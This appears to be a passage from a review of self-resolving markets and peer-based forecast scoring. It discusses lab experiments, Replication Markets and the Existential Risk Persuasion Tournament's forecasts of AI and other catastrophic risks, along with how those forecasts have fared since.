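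The self-resolving markets were more accurate, with a mean squared error of 0.012 against 0.033 for the ordinary markets. Almost all of the advantage came from one round, in which the ordinary market closed at 72%, the self-resolving one at 24%, and the true share was 28%. Without that round, the errors are 0.013 for the self-resolving markets and 0.014 for the ordinary ones. Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams acknowledge that ten rounds are too few for statistical conclusions.

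They explain the similarity by what they call the face value hypothesis, which resembles Alexander's argument about isolated teams. Under this hypothesis, traders all answer the question itself because it is the only thing each can expect the others to notice. One participant said afterwards that they did this because it wasn't clear what else to do. The instructions may have encouraged this, since they described the price as the market's judgment of the probability in light of the draws.

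*Self-resolving Information Markets* (Ahlstrom-Vij, 2020) reported a larger experiment, which again used urns and found the average accuracy of the two kinds of market "practically equivalent". According to Lehmann, the participants came from Prolific, traded play money for about ten minutes, and did very badly on a test of the rules. People who don't realise that a market settles on its own price will naturally trade as if it settled on the truth.

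Slamka, Jank and Skiera (2012), in *Second-Generation Prediction Markets for Information Aggregation*, compared an ordinary market with three self-resolving markets, which paid traders without using the outcome. One paid the closing price at a random time, another paid the closing price on a fixed date, and the third paid an average of prices weighted by trading volume. All three did almost as well as the ordinary market, and trading differed only in the last few hours, when a trader has the most to gain from pushing a closing price. But the experiment had only 78 participants, and Lehmann notes that the self-resolving markets did no better than chance on yes-or-no questions. If the participants knew nothing about the answers, we can learn little from their forecasts about whether a payment rule makes people share what they know.

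Urns avoid that problem because every draw is informative. They also meet the assumptions behind the proofs of honest reporting unusually well, because the draws are independent, nobody starts with a strong opinion, and everyone agrees on what a black ball means. But forecasters of AI catastrophe disagree about what the evidence means, and no trader in these experiments had to decide whether to report a conclusion that she expected the others to reject.

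The participants also had little time to find a strategy that paid more than honesty. Lehmann describes an experiment by Gao and colleagues (2014) in which people played a simple matching game many times and could see what each combination of answers would earn. They soon coordinated on false answers that paid more, and ended up less truthful than a group on flat pay. This was a harsh test of paying people to match, because the game made cheating easy and honesty required no effort. But a professional forecaster who enters repeated reciprocal tournaments would have the same opportunity to learn.

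Results from 2025 experiments are also mixed. In one that Lehmann reviews, participants had to work out which of two boxes they were drawing marbles from, and could get draws by doing unpaid tasks. Those paid for the right answer did the most tasks, those whose pay depended on their peers did fewer, and those on flat pay did the fewest. In another, Atanasov and colleagues found that scoring people against a combination of their peers' forecasts improved accuracy on low-probability events about as much as Brier scoring did. In *Follow the money, not the majority* (Baillon, Tereick and Wang, 2025), participants choose whether to endorse a statement and trade an asset whose value depends on how many others endorse it. Lehmann reports that this kind of market did not make answers more truthful than flat pay did. *Collective Intelligence in Science* (Osipov and Osipov, 2026) proposes adding a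 chat to a self-resolving play-money market so that experts can share their evidence directly, and supports the idea with an equilibrium argument.

### Replication Markets

The Replication Markets project collected forecasts for a US defence research programme on whether about 3,000 published claims in the social and behavioural sciences would hold up if other researchers repeated the work. The project scored its surveys with a peer-based method, described in *Replication Markets* (2020). An algorithm estimates each outcome from people's answers, estimates how often such estimates are wrong, and adjusts the scores for those errors.

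Suppose the algorithm's guesses are wrong 20% of the time in either direction, and a forecaster gives a claim a 70% chance of replicating. Her Brier penalty should be 0.09 if it replicates and 0.49 if it doesn't. The adjusted rule gives her a penalty of −0.043 when the algorithm guesses yes and 0.623 when it guesses no. If the claim really would replicate, her expected penalty is 0.8 × (−0.043) + 0.2 × 0.623 = 0.09, the same as if she were scored on the true outcome. If it wouldn't, the same calculation gives 0.49. A single score can be badly wrong, but the errors average out over hundreds of claims.

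This works only if the algorithm has the right error rates, which it must estimate from the answers themselves. If nearly everyone believes the same false finding, the algorithm will count it as true. Forecasters can also coordinate deliberately. In one round the organisers discovered that about a third of the surveys came from a coordinated attack, which would have changed some forecasts and prizes, though less than they had feared. The team was encouraged by how the survey scores related to the markets, but that relationship is encouraging only if both are accurate.

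Another replication market paid traders according to its final prices, but the organisers adopted that rule only after trading had ended. The market covered Many Labs 2, a large project that repeated psychology experiments, and it correctly predicted 75% of the results. The organisers changed the rule because the replications took much longer than planned, and Lehmann notes that no trader objected. *Predicting replicability* (2021) explains that the contracts had promised one token if a finding replicated and nothing if it didn't. Everyone had therefore traded expecting to be paid on the real results, so the market didn't test self-resolution.

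### When the common view is wrong

When the public evidence is good, the answer that matches one's peers is usually also the right one. Karger and colleagues gave participants a link to historical data for every question. For the S&P 500, the median estimates were 4,200 in the unscored group, 4,204 in the Brier group and 4,210 in the reciprocal group. Participants would have given nearly the same number whether they reported their own belief or guessed everyone else's, so questions like this can't be used to tell the two apart.

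Researchers could give every forecaster the same misleading clue, give a few of them a better one, and pay two equally skilled groups to match each other's forecasts. They could then test whether real forecasters hold back their private evidence as much as the equilibrium model predicts, and whether larger teams or bigger prizes change how much they hold back.

Such an experiment still couldn't show that anyone's honest beliefs about 2100 are accurate. Reciprocal scoring relies on a panel of forecasters with proven accuracy, and superforecasters have proved theirs on questions that resolved soon enough to be scored. The forecasters in the COVID-19 study could learn within five months that they had underestimated deaths in 2020 by about 100,000, and could ask what they had missed. Two teams that agree on the risk of extinction this century may share an equally large error and never find out.

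## Peer-scored forecasts of AI and nuclear catastrophe

In June 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, where Karger is research director, opened a four-month tournament on nuclear war, AI, pandemics and other threats to humanity. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, or XPT, drew 169 people. About half were superforecasters and half were experts, most of them on one of these threats. They first forecast alone, then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts and revised their forecasts. In the third stage the organisers combined these into mixed teams, and in the fourth each team looked at the other teams' forecasts. Participants explained their forecasts in writing throughout, producing more than five million words.

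### What the organisers paid for

Karger described the payments in Rodriguez and Harris's interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024). For short-run questions, the institute set aside money to pay bonuses in 2024 and 2030 under a proper scoring rule. It also gave cash prizes to people whose explanations and comments their teammates voted most useful. Accuracy bonuses don't work for questions about 2100 because, Karger says, it is hard to get people to care about $10 they would receive then.

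For the long-run questions about existential risk, the organisers asked each participant for their own probability and for predictions of what superforecasters and experts in the field would say. They rewarded accuracy on the two predictions and paid nothing for the participant's own probability.

In Alexander's contest, a team submits one number as both its forecast and its guess about the other teams' numbers. The XPT asked for these separately, so someone who thought AI had a 20% chance of causing extinction, and expected everyone else to say 1%, could enter both figures. This removed the penalty for reporting private information, but also any financial reason to take care over the 20%. She might have worked harder on it anyway while trying to predict the others, or to win her teammates' votes. She could also have exaggerated it to alarm readers without being penalized.

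Hadshar's summary of the AI results, written with the institute, lists "incentivized" forecasts as an advantage over earlier surveys. For dates after 2030, only the predictions about other people were incentivized. The probabilities the institute published as its main results were unpaid, so they can't be used to test whether paying people to match one another produces good forecasts. Peer scoring matters in the XPT as a way of ranking the forecasters, so that readers can see whether those who best understood the others were more or less worried.

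### The forecasts of 2022

The institute defined a catastrophe as more than a tenth of humanity dying within five years, and extinction as the population falling below 5,000. The median superforecaster gave a 9% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 1% chance of extinction, while the median expert gave 20% and 6%. These forecasts predate the release of ChatGPT, so they are best read as a record of opinion in 2022.

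Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were more likely than AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100, at 4% compared with 2.13%. But they thought AI was more likely to cause extinction, at 0.38% compared with 0.074% for nuclear weapons. Experts were more worried about both, and the two groups differed most on AI. The table gives the median forecasts of AI risk for each group and for the fifth of each group that best predicted other people's answers.

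| AI risk | All superforecasters (88) | AI experts (29 or 30) | Top fifth of superforecasters (16) | Top fifth of experts (5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 0.002% | 0.08% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 0.088% | 0.24% |
| Catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% | 0.46% | 0.5% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 1.82% | 3% |

The people with the best peer scores gave lower probabilities in every comparison. The difference is large for extinction but small for catastrophe by 2100 among superforecasters. The expert figures need particular caution because the median of five forecasts is a single person's forecast.

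The pattern also holds for the risk of extinction from any cause. The economist Matt Clancy (2023) notes in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* that superforecasters in the top fifth put this risk at 0.4%, while those in the bottom fifth put it at 7%. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%.

### Better judges, or better acquainted?

Clancy takes the pattern as a reason to trust the lower numbers. He argues that people who can predict what their opponents will say plausibly understand their opponents' arguments best, and these people gave low estimates. He thinks there is about a three in four chance that the superforecasters, rather than the experts, are right. The participants most worried about AI also seem to him generally pessimistic. The most worried third gave a 0.14% chance of a natural catastrophe, such as an asteroid strike, by 2100, compared with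 0.01% for the least worried third. Finally, he cites thin evidence that biosecurity experts had overestimated the number of biological attacks in the decade to 2022.

Hadshar gives a less flattering explanation for superforecasters' better peer scores. Their advantage over experts came from predicting other superforecasters, and the two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. Superforecasters are a fairly small community and have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another, so they may know each other's habits without knowing anything more about AI.

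Experts didn't have the same advantage in predicting other experts, as they should have if acquaintance were the only explanation. But the experts weren't a community in the same sense, since someone who studies nuclear weapons has no special insight into what AI researchers will say. Acquaintance also doesn't easily explain the differences among superforecasters. The top fifth's own median estimate for AI extinction was less than a quarter of the group's median of 0.38%, and it should have been close to that figure if they had done well simply by being typical members of the group.

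Another possible explanation is that people tend to assume that others think as they do. Suppose everyone's prediction of the superforecasters' median falls halfway between their own belief and the actual median of 0.38%. Someone who believes 0.01% predicts about 0.2% and misses by about 0.2 percentage points. Someone who believes 10% predicts about 5.2% and misses by about 4.8 points. The second error is about 25 times as large, whatever the real risk is, because a probability can't be below zero and so no one's belief can be far below the median.

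How a score measures distance matters a great deal here. If people think in ratios and the score measures distance in ratios, the unworried forecaster in this example predicts 0.06%, which is six times too low, and the worried one predicts 1.9%, which is five times too high, so neither has much of an advantage. A score based on percentage points favours people with low estimates whenever the group they are predicting also has low estimates.

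The journal article on the tournament, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), reports that people who were strongly convinced of the risk from AI overestimated others' long-range forecasts of that risk. This error doesn't count directly against their view of AI. If the risk really is 20%, someone who forecasts 20% is right about AI even if she wrongly expects her colleagues to agree.

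Mispredicting other people's forecasts could still count indirectly against a forecaster's own. A person who is surprised by how few others agree with her may not have understood their objections, and if so she should be less sure of herself. A later project by the institute brought together 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI and had them spend perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the question. In the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Karger said that by the end they largely understood each other's arguments. Yet their estimates converged very little, with the worried group at about 25% and the sceptics at 0.1%. Misunderstanding may explain why some people mispredict their opponents' forecasts, but it doesn't seem to be the main reason they disagree.

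Karger and colleagues offer a psychological explanation in their 2025 article. People look for evidence that confirms what they already think, and do so more freely when events are less likely to embarrass them. As support, they note that strong believers in AI risk made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones. That is suggestive, but Karger gave a more innocent explanation for the same pattern in the interview. Near the start of an exponential curve, people who expect it to continue and people who expect it to flatten will make similar forecasts for the next two years. The psychological explanation also applies to both sides, since someone who puts the risk by 2100 at 0.01% is just as safe from embarrassment.

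After four months of argument, with prizes for persuasion, neither group in the tournament had materially changed the other's views. This is clear evidence against the assumption of a common prior, which the self-resolving market relies on.

### The first 38 answers

By 2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had known outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares those outcomes with the forecasts and reports that both groups badly underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probabilities the groups gave to the results that AI systems achieved.

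| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

In an earlier experiment, run by the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt between 2021 and 2023, both AI experts and superforecasters also underestimated progress on tests such as MATH, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field.

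The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. These climate results make it harder to believe that the experts understood technology better and that we should therefore prefer their 3% to the superforecasters' 0.38%. Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts working in their own fields were about equally accurate.

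Both groups forecast far better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules: assuming nothing would change and extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still didn't clearly beat extending the trend.

The check also found that participants who had been more accurate on the 38 questions were neither more nor less worried about 2100, with correlations close to zero for each of the long-term risks. The people who were best at predicting other forecasters, however, were less worried than average. This weakens Clancy's argument, because if good judgment explained both good peer scores and low estimates, we would expect people who predicted events well to give low estimates too. Hadshar does cite evidence that people with good peer scores tend to be accurate on short-range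 questions. Good peer scores could be weakly linked to both accuracy and low estimates even if accuracy and low estimates are not linked to each other. The 38 questions are also a rough measure of anyone's skill, since many were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen.

Because the superforecasters were wrong about the speed of AI, they may also have underestimated its dangers. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence, defined as AI that can cheaply replace human labour, had arrived by 2070. The 78 superforecasters who answered raised their median for extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts who answered raised theirs from 2% to 6%. A superforecaster who now expects AI to arrive much sooner than she did in 2022 should therefore, by her own estimates, consider extinction several times as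 likely. Her estimate would still be far below the experts' because most of the disagreement is about what happens once such systems exist.

The next batch of XPT questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. These results may not settle much about extinction. In the project with 22 participants, the best short-term question anyone found was expected to narrow the 25-point gap by only about one percentage point.

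### Who took part, and how hard they tried

Several participants described the tournament in comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. One spent about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast and often waited more than a week for feedback, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning. He said his team felt like a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. Another doubted that comment threads suited such a complicated subject and had wanted to set up calls.

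Karger watched the discussions as they happened and told Rodriguez in an interview that some were excellent, while others were like two ten-year-olds arguing about something they didn't understand. He said critics can always argue that people should have spent more time, but that the XPT got more engagement from its participants than any earlier study of these risks. His better answer is the project with 22 people, who had far more discussion and still disagreed almost as much. Poor discussion therefore probably doesn't explain the gap between the groups, but it may well have made the peer predictions worse, because people who skim each other's notes will be bad at guessing each other's numbers.

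Experts dropped out far more often than superforecasters (51% against 19%). Karger accepts that this is a big problem for measuring how much people changed their minds. He is less worried about the main estimates, because people gave independent forecasts at the start and those who stayed barely changed theirs.

Who chose to take part seems a more serious problem. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which has long been concerned with extinction, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. One commenter suggested that entering a forecasting tournament is normal for a superforecaster but unusual for an expert, so the experts who joined may have been unusually open to strange ideas. Three superforecasters told Karger they wouldn't take part because they thought the experts were simply wrong about the risks, and their absence would have made the remaining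 group look more worried than superforecasters in general. Karger also suspects that some of the most worried experts were too busy trying to reduce the risks to spend 50 hours forecasting them.

Reviewers for The Unjournal, which publishes evaluations of research, wanted further statistical analysis. Readers can easily misunderstand the report's fairly narrow confidence intervals around each group's median. These intervals describe how much the median might vary with a different sample of similar people, not how unsure each forecaster was or how far the whole group might be from the truth.

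The most troubling result came from a separate survey of the public. When the institute asked for the risk of extinction as odds (one in so many) instead of a percentage, people's estimates were about a million times lower. One of the institute's employees, giving his personal view, thought the effect would be smaller among experts, who mostly had settled views, and among superforecasters, who are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but a much smaller effect would still matter, because if a question's wording made everyone's answer ten times too high, their peer scores wouldn't reveal it.

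### Choosing whose opinion to predict

When the interviewer asked why predicting a group's opinion should lead to the truth, Karger replied that it depends on the group. If he paid someone to predict a random New Yorker's view on a complex subject, he said, that person might well answer 50%, because they would expect the New Yorker to say 50%.

The choice of panel matters among well-informed groups too. If the XPT had used Alexander's design, with a single number for each person, and its participants had guessed the medians correctly, those paid to match superforecasters would have put the risk of extinction from AI at 0.38%, and those paid to match AI experts would have put it at 3%. With the two sides of the 22-person project as the panels, the answers would have been 0.1% and 25%. Each contest would have paid out promptly, but the organiser would have largely decided the result by choosing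 the panel, and that choice would have taught her nothing about AI.

For short-range questions, an organizer can choose a panel by its track record. The 2026 review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends tracking which kinds of forecaster do best on near-term AI questions, but it calls extending such methods to long-term questions an open problem. The XPT illustrates the difficulty. Experts have the better record on AI tests and superforecasters on climate technology, but neither record is correlated with beliefs about extinction.

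Karger advises against choosing between the groups' forecasts where possible. He suggests making a decision twice, once with each group's numbers, to see whether the answer changes. Sometimes it doesn't, as when the organisers asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks. Both groups gave the largest share to AI, despite their eightfold disagreement about extinction. The groups differed on how to divide $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on any of these risks. By the end of the tournament, superforecasters put nuclear weapons ahead of AI, while experts still put AI first.

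Clancy has to choose between the experts' and the superforecasters' forecasts to judge whether speeding up science is worth the danger that it will bring forward engineered pandemics. Using the experts' forecasts, faster science does more harm than good if humanity's long-run future is worth more than 100 to 500 years of the world's present wellbeing. That threshold rises to at least 20,000 years with the superforecasters' forecasts. He sides mostly with the superforecasters, partly because of their peer scores, and recommends pursuing faster science while working separately to reduce the risks. If research funders followed his advice and the experts turned out to be right, then under his model, trusting the lower forecast would have brought the danger closer.
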